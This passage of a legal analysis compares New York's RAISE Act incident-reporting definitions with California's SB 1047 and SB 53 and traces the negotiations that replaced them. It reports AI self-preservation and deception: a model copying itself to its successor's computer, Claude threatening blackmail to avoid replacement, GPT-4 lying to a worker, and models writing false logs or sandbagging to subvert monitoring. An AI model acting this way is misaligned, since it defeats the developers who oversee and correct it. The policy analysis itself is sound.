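| 5 June 2024 | SB 1047 | Separate limits, with a test of increased risk for autonomous behaviour only |
| 18 June 2024 | SB 1047 with the committee's changes | The incident must demonstrably increase the risk |
| 3 September 2024 | SB 1047, final text | The same |
| 5 March 2025 | RAISE Act, introduced in the Assembly | The incident must provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk |
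| 27 March 2025 | RAISE Act, first Senate print | The same |
| 3 June 2025 | RAISE Act, Senate A print | The same |
| 9 June 2025 | RAISE Act, B print | The same, with known critical harm as a separate route |

New York's wording of the evidence condition and the four kinds of incident did not change between the first Senate print and the B print, but they cover less in the B print because it narrowed the definition of critical harm. The next table compares the final text of SB 1047, from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), with the B print.

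| Part of the definition | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, B print |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has already happened | No separate clause | "a known incidence of critical harm" |
| Link to risk | "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" | "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
| Models | "covered model or covered model derivative" | "frontier model" |
| Autonomous behaviour | "other than at the request of a user" | Identical |
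| Weights | Six events, from theft to escape | The same six |
| Controls | "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" | "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" |
| Unauthorized use | Only use "to cause or materially enable critical harm" | Any unauthorized use |

The last row shows the most important change after the one to the risk test. Suppose some teenagers get an employee's password and use an unreleased model to write poems. SB 1047 would not have made this a reportable unauthorized use, because they were not trying to cause critical harm. New York's version does not require that intent. If the model was dangerous, the teenagers' access to it might be evidence of an increased risk, whatever they did with it.

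SB 1047's wording was also ambiguous. It covered incidents that increased the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of any of the following", then listed four kinds of event. This could mean that a theft had increased the risk, or that the harm itself would come about through a theft. The B print of New York's bill removes the ambiguity by listing the four kinds as incidents.

The other differences are smaller. The word "any" emphasizes that no type of control is exempt. SB 1047's derivatives included copies of a model that somebody had trained further or combined with other software. The B print doesn't mention such copies in its definition of a safety incident, although a lightly modified copy of a frontier model is presumably still a frontier model. SB 1047's critical harm also included damage of $500 million or more, half of New York's figure.

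### Whether the list is too broad

Taken alone, the entries on autonomous behaviour and unauthorized use are extremely broad. They cover both the unwanted hotel booking and the borrowed password, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could see thousands of such events a day. An opponent of the bill could fairly object that no state office needs reports of them.

Mowshowitz split this part of the definition into two requirements, that the event "has to involve one of the four things listed" and that it has to provide evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. The hotel booking and the password fail the second requirement even on the most literal reading, because neither is evidence of any increase in that risk, however small.

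The reply is weaker for the many events connected to dangerous subjects. Users constantly try to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and some succeed. Each success with a question about weapons is arguably both an unauthorized use and a failure of controls, and may be slight evidence that the safeguards are worse than the developer thought. The definition set no minimum size for the increase in risk, so the developer would have had to decide which of these cases to report. The penalties applied to failing to report and to knowingly filing false or misleading reports, so a cautious company had reason to report every doubtful case.

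The objection about breadth therefore applies more to the evidence condition than to the list. Adding the word "materially" before "increased risk" would have answered much of it. Narrowing the list, as California had done at various stages, would have had greater drawbacks. Limiting it to sustained unsafe behaviour, for example, might have excluded the model that changed the chlorine setting once.

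Mowshowitz also addressed the complaint that having to file a report within three days would distract a company from dealing with the incident. He responded with a two-sentence sample report, which gave the date on which someone gained unauthorized access to the model and stated that "this makes us more worried about future unauthorized access".

The sample is slightly too short, because the developer had to explain why the event qualified, and further unauthorized access is not in itself critical harm. A third sentence would have to link the access to critical harm, perhaps by noting that the model can help with biological weapons once someone removes its safeguards. Even so, such a report takes minutes to write. Most of a developer's work would have been examining the incidents and deciding which ones met the condition.

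## How the original definition was replaced

The State Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June 2025, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Six months later, the bill's sponsors gave up its original definition of a safety incident in private negotiations with Governor Hochul, who wanted New York to copy California's law. They kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to a much narrower set of events.

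### What the industry objected to

Technology trade groups opposed the bill before and after it passed, mostly over provisions other than the incident definition. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), dated three days before the vote, criticized the definition most directly. It called the definition "ambiguous" and warned that developers would have to account for "theoretical incidents that could prove impossible to accurately track".

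The memorandum addressed the A print, but the B print has the same evidence condition. "Theoretical" describes that condition poorly, since an incident had to have happened and to provide evidence that others could examine. It is fairer to call the definition ambiguous, because it set neither a baseline nor a minimum for the increase in risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also found some of the bill's key definitions too broad or unclear, according to *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

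Two other groups objected to the bill in letters that do not mention the definition of a safety incident. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) argued that a developer should not be liable for what others do with its model, just as an engine maker should not be liable for a mechanic's bad repair. Hedger (2025), writing for the trade association NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, argued that standards such as "unreasonable risk" were too vague, that states should not each write their own AI rules, and that forcing companies to describe potential harms raised free speech concerns.

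The complaints about liability overstated what the bill did. The B print let the attorney general sue a developer for breaching its own duties under the Act, but gave victims no new right to sue. CCIA (2026) was still objecting in January to a rule that stopped developers from shifting liability to users, although neither the B print nor the amending bill contains such a rule.

The campaign against the bill was well funded. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising, according to disclosure and advertising records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against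 Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress.

Bores told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some had engaged with the details. He complained that Californian venture capital groups had declined to negotiate over the wording and then spent money to defeat the bill. Its supporters included labour groups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and 84% of New Yorkers backed it in one poll.

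### California's law as the alternative

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, which gave the industry a specific text to ask New York to adopt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that California lawmakers had narrowed the bill's reporting duty in the weeks before it passed, so that a theft of model weights counted only if it led to death or injury.

Julie Samuels, head of the New York industry group Tech:NYC, argued that matching California would create a national standard without waiting for Congress. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsors wanted California's law to be a minimum that other states could build on. The case for uniformity applies to definitions as well as deadlines, because with different definitions, a company operating in both states would have to check each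 suspicious event against both and might owe a report to only one state.

Both sides raised money for Hochul while the bill awaited her decision. Bores co-hosted an October event that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election, and Samuels and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, helped her raise money in San Francisco. One person who had seen Hochul's proposed changes guessed that Leading the Future had scared her. Her spokesperson replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions". The fundraising shows how much each side cared about the bill, but not why Hochul preferred California's text.

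### Hochul's proposal

The legislature formally delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December, giving her ten days, excluding Sundays, to act. That week she sent lawmakers a draft chapter amendment that crossed out the entire bill and substituted SB 53 almost word for word. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, published in Transformer, first reported the draft. Bloomberg Government, which saw the proposal, confirmed the close match in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

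The change to incident reporting was already apparent. Lapowsky wrote that companies would have to report only after harm had occurred, rather than on "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk. This is nearly right, but California's definition also covers a model deceiving its developer, which can be reportable before anyone is hurt. City & State listed the same change among the key differences, but described the original as requiring a report when a company believed harm "may be imminent". The B print had no imminence test, so stolen weights could have been reportable even if an attack was likely to be years away.

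Three people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that legislative leaders at first would not accept a straight copy of California's law, and that a veto looked likely if Hochul did not change her position. A source told Lapowsky that Hochul's message was "Take it or leave it." Another source saw little difference between signing the proposal and vetoing the bill, because the same companies already had these duties in California. A copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

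Industry groups may not have wanted everything in the proposal. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Lapowsky does not identify the wording, and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

### The federal executive order

On 11 December, two days after Hochul received the bill, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to argue that state disclosure rules compel speech or regulate business outside the state. The order did not repeal any state law, so the RAISE Act could still go ahead, but it faced a greater risk of a lawsuit.

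Hochul sent her proposal before Trump signed the order, so the order does not explain it, although he had announced that week that he would sign. The order did give New York more reason to match California's law, since a matching law was harder to attack as one of "50 discordant" standards. When Hochul signed the bill, she called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind, as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. In the same article, Bores called the outcome a defeat for Trump's attempt to stop the Act.

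### The deal at signing

Hochul and the sponsors reached an agreement in the week before she signed the bill on 19 December. The agreement used California's law as its base and restored some of what her proposal had removed. The table's middle column draws on press accounts of her proposal.

| | Original text | Hochul's proposal | Amended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Known critical harm, or a listed event that meets the evidence condition | California's definition | California's definition |
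| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Is reasonable belief enough? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The shorter deadline and the rule on reasonable belief improve on California's law, as the sponsors said, but both were already in the B print, so the sponsors had only recovered them. The governor's approval memo mentions only the rule that a report is due within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), adds reasonable belief, and the amending bill includes both triggers.

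By contrast, the oversight office, now called DIGIT, was new. Under the B print, developers would have reported to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, neither of which could make rules under the Act. DIGIT can make rules, and the large developers fund the office. The agreement also tightened the wording on safety plans, which must describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks rather than just how it approaches them, according to Route Fifty.

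In return, the sponsors gave up the ban on unsafe releases, the test based on computing costs and the original definition of an incident. Losing the cost test affects incident reporting less than the other duties, because every frontier developer must still report incidents. However, only the large developers face a penalty if they don't.

Replacing the original definition made the 72-hour reporting deadline much less useful. For example, developers no longer have to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours if it has hurt nobody. The sponsors' announcement obscures this change. It states that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe "a safety incident has occurred", which is the original term, and doesn't mention that the agreement had replaced it with a narrower one.

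### The record of bargaining over the definition

There is no public record of the offers and counter-offers on the incident definition. New York does not publish negotiations over chapter amendments, and the accounts from December 2025 focus on the deadline, the penalties and the release ban. The best evidence that the two sides argued about the definition comes from interviews in a San Francisco Public Press article written shortly before the amendment passed.

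State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to reporting. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," Gounardes said, adding that the sponsors might try to change it later. His spokesman, Billy Richling, said the sponsors had written the clause on stolen weights to "close a loophole" and considered a theft enough of a red flag to report. It is not known whether they offered a compromise, such as keeping the old rule for thefts alone.

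Under the original definition, a theft of model weights had to be reported only if it also met the evidence condition, so the article overstates the requirement when it calls these reports "unconditional".

Hochul's reasons are harder to reconstruct. In the approval memo, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This could well refer to the evidence condition, which gives no measure of "increased risk", but it fits the ban on "unreasonable risk" at least as well. She did not explain there why the old definition had to be replaced, and she called the changes "clarifications", which plainly understates the change to the definition.

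The memo also does not fully match the final text. It said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its own knowledge. This would have slightly eased the industry's concern about altered models, but S8828, the amending bill, has no such provision.

The sponsors probably accepted the deal to avoid a veto. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers refused her text. Bores said the result had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes was happy with the outcome but did not consider it "the end of the conversation".

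Industry reaction was favourable. In *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, Samuels (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Four days after the signing, Berman and Oberfield counted the deadline as a loss for the industry and the narrower range of reportable acts as a win.

### Repeal and replacement

Lawmakers introduced the Assembly version of the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced S8828 in the Senate two days later. Section 2 of the bill repeals the entire Article 44-B that the 2025 act added to the General Business Law, including the original definition, and adds a new article with the same number.

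Because of this method, S8828 does not show the old definition struck through, as an ordinary amendment would, so a reader has to find the B print to see what changed. Citations can also be confusing, because section 1420 is the definitions section in both versions. "Safety incident" was defined in subdivision 13 of the original section, and "critical safety incident" is defined in subdivision 4 of the new one.

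The Senate passed S8828 on 28 January, again by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to the AI Law Wiki. The legislature delivered it to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March.

### Whether the original definition was ever in force

Going by the plain wording of the two acts, the original definition was in force for the eight days before Hochul signed S8828. Section 3 of the B print made the act take effect "on the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law", which was 19 March 2026, and Hochul's agreement with the sponsors could not postpone that date.

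The sponsors knew about the deadline. Richling wrote to the San Francisco Public Press that "if we haven't done this by March 19", then lawmakers "are not doing our jobs correctly". Both houses passed the amendment in time, but it reached the governor a day late.

The closing sections of S8828 determine what happened next:

- Section 3 replaces the ninety-day rule in the 2025 act with the date 1 January 2027.
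- Section 5 puts that change into effect immediately, but delays the repeal and the new article until the date on which the 2025 act takes effect.

From 27 March the original article was no longer in operation, although it had not yet been repealed. The drafters evidently expected Hochul to sign before 19 March, in which case the original would never have started. Her late signature leaves some doubt about when the repeal happens, because section 5 ties it to the date on which the 2025 act "takes effect", and that act had already taken effect. The sensible reading is that section 3 reset the date, so the repeal also waits until 1 January 2027. Otherwise the new article would have applied at once, and changing the date would have had no purpose.

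If a developer had learned on 20 March that someone had stolen the weights of a model able to help with biological weapons, it would have had until 23 March to report the theft. S8828 has no clause cancelling duties that arose during the eight days, so the attorney general could in theory argue that a developer broke the law by not reporting such a theft. A court might be reluctant to penalize a developer under a rule that both houses had already voted to postpone. A theft discovered on 25 March would raise a further difficulty, because the 72-hour deadline would have fallen after the duty was suspended.

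## The amended definition: four kinds of critical safety incident

The amended text replaces the original's single test with a list of four kinds of event. Section 1420(4), in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if this "results in death or bodily injury"
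- harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- a "loss of control" over a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two limits

An event has to fit at least one of these four kinds, and there is no general clause for other serious events. In the original text, every event on the list had to meet the evidence condition. The amended text instead sets a condition for each kind. The clauses on weights and loss of control include the injury condition, and the clause on catastrophic risk requires harm. The deception clause requires no harm, but the deception has to demonstrate an increased risk.

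### Access to the weights

The clause on weights covers three acts. Access means reaching the weights, for example by opening the files that hold them. Modification means changing them, for example by training the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Exfiltration means copying them out of the developer's systems. "Unauthorized" presumably applies to all three, since a developer modifies its own weights whenever it trains a model.

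The conduct must involve the weights themselves. Someone who logs in with a stolen password can query a model but does not reach its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. The original text covered this as unauthorized use of a model. The amended text does not list unauthorized use, so this activity counts only if it leads to one of the other kinds of incident.

The clause does not limit who commits the act, so it would cover a burglar, a foreign intelligence service or an employee acting without permission. It would probably also cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer, which the original text called "escape".

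An accidental release fits less well. If an engineer uploads the weights to a public website by mistake, the developer could argue that downloading a public file is not unauthorized access. The better answer is that the developer never gave anyone permission to download it, but this dispute did not arise under the original text, which listed "inadvertent release". Malicious use by an insider is even harder to include, because an employee who has permission to open the weights still has authorized access when running the model without its safeguards to plan a poisoning.

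When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, access to them is authorized, and so is modification if the licence allows it. If someone removes the safeguards from such a model and uses it to hurt people, the clause on weights probably does not apply, though the clause on catastrophic risk might.

### What "results in" requires

The amended text does not define "results in". At a minimum, the injury must be one that would not have happened without the access, modification or theft.

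For example, thieves might use a stolen model to write software that locks a hospital's computers. An ambulance has to go to another hospital, and the patient dies on the way. If the thieves could not have written the software without the model, and prompt treatment would have saved the patient, the theft resulted in the death in this minimal sense.

The developer might object that the theft is too remote from the death. The original text had a rule on intervening people that would have supported this objection, but the amended text does not. A court would presumably still set some limit, because almost any event has distant effects, but it would have to look outside the Act for one.

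Section 1427 preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor "may be responsible" for harm from a critical safety incident. In the hospital case, the thieves are plainly to blame for the death, which might help the developer in a dispute over who should pay for the harm. But the theft is still an incident, because it can have resulted in the death even if the developer did nothing wrong.

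The injury may not have to come from using the model. If burglars break into a data centre, break a guard's wrist and leave with a drive containing the weights, the state could argue that the injury resulted from the theft. The developer could reply that the assault caused the injury, not the copying of the weights. If the state's argument succeeded, the developer would have to report this burglary but not the same theft from an empty room.

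A developer may also struggle to learn that an injury has happened, because it can monitor a model on its own servers but not a stolen copy. If the police find that a poisoner had help from an AI model, the developer may be unable to tell whether it was the stolen copy. A developer needs only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred to trigger the reporting duty, but it could take months to form one. A theft in January that leads to an injury in September becomes a critical safety incident only in September.

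### One injury is enough

The amended text does not define "bodily injury". Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", and its rule on emergencies refers to "serious physical injury", but the injury condition leaves out "serious", so a burn or a broken finger should be enough. The word "bodily" suggests that fear or distress is not enough unless it leads to physical harm.

The clauses on weights and loss of control also set no minimum number of victims. The threshold of more than 50 people is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, a term those clauses do not use. If a frontier model controlling a warehouse vehicle ignored a command to stop and broke one worker's foot, the accident would be a critical safety incident even if it had no bearing on mass harm.

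In this respect the amended text is broader than the original, which would have covered the broken foot only if the accident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The accident might have provided that evidence if it showed that the model could ignore commands in other settings. But if the cause was specific to how the warehouse had connected the model to its vehicles, the developer would not have had to report the accident.

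The victim can be anyone, including one of the developer's own employees. Section 1425 requires the model to have a link to New York, but the injury can happen anywhere. If a company offers a model to customers in New York, an injury in Texas or Germany can count as an incident under the Act.

Property damage, however large, does not meet the injury condition. A model that escaped its operators' control and deleted a bank's records might cause $700 million of damage without injuring anyone, in which case the clause on loss of control would not apply. The developer would have to report the event only if it counted as harm from a catastrophic risk, and $700 million is below that term's threshold of more than $1 billion.

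### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The clause on catastrophic risk matters most for financial losses and for misuse by ordinary customers, which the other clauses usually do not cover. It is unsettled whether the harm itself must exceed the threshold for a catastrophic risk, though the better reading is that it does not have to.

The clause corresponds to the original text's "known incidence of critical harm". Both cover harm that has already happened, and neither adds a separate test of evidence. The amended clause omits "known", but this makes little practical difference because the duty to report still depends on what the developer has found out.

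One event can fit more than one clause. If thieves use stolen weights to make a weapon that kills 30 people, the theft counts as a critical safety incident because it resulted in death. The state does not need to decide whether 30 deaths can also be the materialization of a catastrophic risk.

### Loss of control

"Loss of control" is the vaguest term in the definition. The amended text does not define it or specify whose control matters. The definition of catastrophic risk has a similar phrase, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but that phrase describes an act by the model. People can also lose control of a model that has done nothing to escape them, for example when a network fault blocks their command to stop.

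The narrowest reading of "loss of control" covers only cases where people try to stop or correct a model and fail, while the widest covers any harmful behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose a medical assistant program misplaces a decimal point, causing a nurse to give a patient ten times the right dose. This would be an incident on the widest reading but not on the narrowest, because the hospital could have switched the program off at any time and the nurse made the final decision.

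New York took the phrase from SB 53, so California's legislative record offers some guidance on its meaning. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection draws on the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts. It treats loss of control as one type of malfunction, where a model does harm "without the direct control of a human overseer", and lists "reliability issues", such as false statements, as a separate type. The misplaced decimal point looks more like a reliability issue, which counts against the widest reading.

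The same analysis does not support the narrowest reading either. Under the heading "Loss of control", it describes a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but instead drove in circles and crashed into other boats, because that scored more points. The program was not doing what its designers wanted, though they could still have switched it off.

SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also mention "malfunctions" and "loss of control" together as sources of catastrophic risk. New York's findings copy the first part of that sentence but omit those words, so the New York text lacks even this hint.

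The best reading seems to be one between the extremes, under which people lose control of a model when nobody entitled to direct it can stop or correct it in time to prevent the harm. This covers the warehouse vehicle and the network fault but not the wrong dose, which the nurse could have checked. A harder case is one where a company lets a model run a chemical process overnight with nobody watching, and a leak injures a neighbour. The staff could have stopped the model but did not know they needed to. The committee's phrase about "direct control" suggests this should count.

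Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their procedures can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident. The Act gives them little help with this, because a bug can cause people to lose control of a model.

The clause also requires the loss of control to be "causing" death or injury, whereas the clause on weights uses "results in". Lawyers often take a difference in wording as a sign of a difference in meaning. Here the wording probably differs because California's drafters wrote the two phrases at different times. "Causing" was already in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, and "results in" was added later.

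### A model that deceives its developer

Deception is the only one of the four kinds that can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. It has the most detailed wording, with five elements that must all be present:

| Element | Words in the amended text | An event without this element |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | "uses deceptive techniques" | A model switches off a monitor and openly reports doing so |
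| Target | "against the frontier developer" | A model tells a customer that it has tested some software when it has not |
| Purpose | "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | A model falsely tells its developer that an experiment worked |
| Setting | "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Testers set up a scenario to see whether a model will lie about a disabled monitor, and it does |
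| Demonstrated risk | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | A model with no dangerous abilities hides that it has exceeded a limit on web searches |

The amended text does not define "deceptive techniques". They could include writing false log entries, hiding files or deliberately doing badly on a test to conceal an ability. The words "to subvert" imply a purpose, so an honest mistake should not count, such as when a model misreads a settings file and wrongly reports that its monitor is running. The developer would have to distinguish deception from a mistake using the model's other actions and any reasoning it wrote down.

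The technique does not have to work. A model that alters a log to hide what it has done has used deception to subvert monitoring, even if an engineer notices within a minute. But the clause does not cover a model that breaks through its controls openly, though that could be just as dangerous. The original text could have covered that case as autonomous behaviour or a failure of controls.

The model must deceive its developer, and the controls involved must be the developer's. If a bank used a model to process loans and the model deceived the bank's own monitoring software, this would not meet the definition, even if it revealed a serious danger. The same behavior could meet the definition if the model were working for its developer. Developers often use another AI model as a monitor, and misleading that monitor presumably counts as deceiving the developer.

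The exclusion for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior". It presumably exists so that developers can test for deception without having to report every positive result. The exclusion does not apply if a model deceives its developer during training or during an ordinary test of its programming skill.

The committee's September analysis gives several examples of models evading oversight or misbehaving in tests, and none of them seems to meet all five elements:

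- GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots and claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. It deceived the worker, not OpenAI.
- A model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer intended for its successor. This was an experiment, probably one designed to look for such behaviour.
- Models that were losing at chess hacked the opposing program, which was not a developer's safety control.
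- A version of Anthropic's Claude indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. This was also an experiment, and a threat is not in itself a deception.

Summaries of the clause tend to leave out some of its elements. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* includes the target and the increased risk but not the purpose or the exclusion for evaluations. A reader might think a developer has to report a model that lied in a test designed to make it lie.

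### A stricter form of the evidence condition

The amended definition keeps the evidence condition only as a requirement to demonstrate an increased risk. The original text did not require conclusive evidence. Under the amended wording, the deception must happen in a manner that "demonstrates" the increased risk, so the event has to show the increase, not just give some reason to suspect it. The increase must also be material, which excludes the tiny increases that the original text arguably covered.

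In the earlier example of the disabled monitor, finding the monitor switched off raised the probability that the model evades monitoring from 5% to about 51%, which was enough to meet the evidence condition. The finding probably fails the amended test, because the chance of an innocent explanation is still about 49%. Switching off a monitor is also not deceptive in itself.

Then the staff discover that the model wrote a false log entry saying the monitor was on. If such an entry is ten times as likely from a model that evades monitoring as from one that does not, the probability that this model evades monitoring rises to about 91%. The estimated yearly chance of critical harm is now about 91 in 100,000, roughly fifteen times the developer's first estimate of about 6 in 100,000. If the risk of harm on the scale described in the amended text rises by a similar factor, the developer would find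 it hard to deny that the event demonstrates a material increase in that risk. The false entry also meets the definition's requirement of deception.

As under the original text, the event only has to reveal a danger that already existed. Davis Polk paraphrases the clause as covering deception that "materially increases" catastrophic risk. Under that wording, the developer could argue that one false log entry had not made a catastrophe more likely.

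Like the original, the amended text sets no baseline for measuring the increase. The developer's most recent risk assessment is again the most practical choice. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model, so there should be a document to compare with the model's later behavior. For a model used only inside the company, the summaries sent to the state could serve the same purpose.

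### The comparison with SB 53

New York's four clauses match California's word for word. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, they are in section 22757.11(d), and the definition of a critical safety incident differs from New York's only in numbering and punctuation. The definition of catastrophic risk is also the same, apart from details such as "fifty" for "50".

The injury condition on stolen weights therefore came from California, where lawmakers added it during the summer of 2025. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out an earlier and broader version of the list:

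| Kind of incident | SB 53 in July 2025 | Final SB 53 and New York's amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from its materialization | The same words, with a changed definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
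| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July clause on weights was also broader than New York's original text, because it had no evidence condition. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if the theft had no bearing on mass harm.

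The clause on catastrophic risk kept its wording, but the definition of catastrophic risk changed. Under the July version, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a model's assistance in a cyberattack could qualify. The final version requires a single incident and, for cyberattacks, a model acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a gang directed a model in attacks on forty hospitals over six months, the attacks could have met the July definition if they caused enough harm. They would probably fall outside the final definition on both grounds.

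The committee's September analysis lists the new harm requirements among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy the bill's opponents. It does not mention the new condition on deception, which also reduced what developers would have to report.

The two laws differ in other provisions that affect how far the shared definition reaches. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models below the computing threshold, while New York's law has no such provision. Morrison Foerster points out that SB 53 also lacks New York's requirement that a model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

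The same words could also come to mean different things in the two states. DIGIT could define "loss of control" or "bodily injury" by rule, but California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no such broad power. That office's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, invites reports of critical safety incidents but does not explain the undefined terms.

DIGIT was still being set up in September 2026, when it got its first full-time employee, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The definition has not changed since the spring. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), an online copy from 14 November, lists the last update as 3 April.

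Section 1429 of the Act also allows DIGIT to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The state might try to use this power to require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody. However, the section's examples are more modest, such as further information after an incident, and a developer would object that lawmakers deliberately chose the injury condition. It is unclear which side would win.

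Any rule New York adopts could attract attention beyond the state. Illinois's July 2026 law "closely tracks" the definitions in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### From the original kinds to the amended ones

The change of definition is easy to miss in accounts of the amendment. Morrison Foerster, for example, lists three changes to the RAISE Act: the revenue test, the lower penalties and the later effective date. The firm describes critical safety incidents elsewhere in the article but does not mention that their definition replaced a different one.

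The table below matches each part of the original definition, as AGORA reproduces it, with the nearest part of the amended one. "Dropped" means the amended text has no corresponding kind, though such an event could still be reportable if it led to harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception is newly listed as a separate kind, but the original text could have covered many cases of it as autonomous behaviour or a failure of controls.

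| Original text | Nearest kind in the amended text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Known critical harm | Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Kept, with a different scale of harm |
| Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Narrowed |
| Theft or misappropriation of weights, or unauthorized access to them | Unauthorized access or exfiltration resulting in death or bodily injury | Narrowed |
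| Inadvertent release of weights | The same, if strangers' downloads count as unauthorized access | Narrowed |
| Escape of weights | Exfiltration by the model itself, resulting in death or bodily injury | Narrowed |
| Malicious use of weights by someone with permission to access them | None | Dropped |
| Failure of controls on modifying a model | Unauthorized modification of weights resulting in death or bodily injury | Narrowed |
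| Failure of other controls, such as a filter for dangerous requests | None, unless a model subverts them by deception | Dropped |
| Unauthorized use of a model | None | Dropped |
| No separate kind | A model deceiving its developer | New |
| No equivalent | A single injury from loss of control or access to weights, with no bearing on mass harm | New |

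## Who must report, to whom and how fast

New York and California define a critical safety incident in the same words, but a developer has 72 hours to report one to New York and 15 days to report it to California. The reporting period also starts at a different point in each state, and New York can impose a higher penalty for a second or later failure to report.

### The three regimes compared

The original text required only "large developers" to report, according to JD Supra's summary. These were developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the computing, according to the definition quoted by Granted AI, a website about grants. The amended text and SB 53 require every frontier developer to report.

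| | Original text | Amended text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Discovering the incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
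| Recipient | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Public access to reports | Apparently no special rule | Exempt from the freedom of information law | Exempt from the public records law |

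A report to DIGIT must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, which the original text did not require.

### What starts the 72 hours

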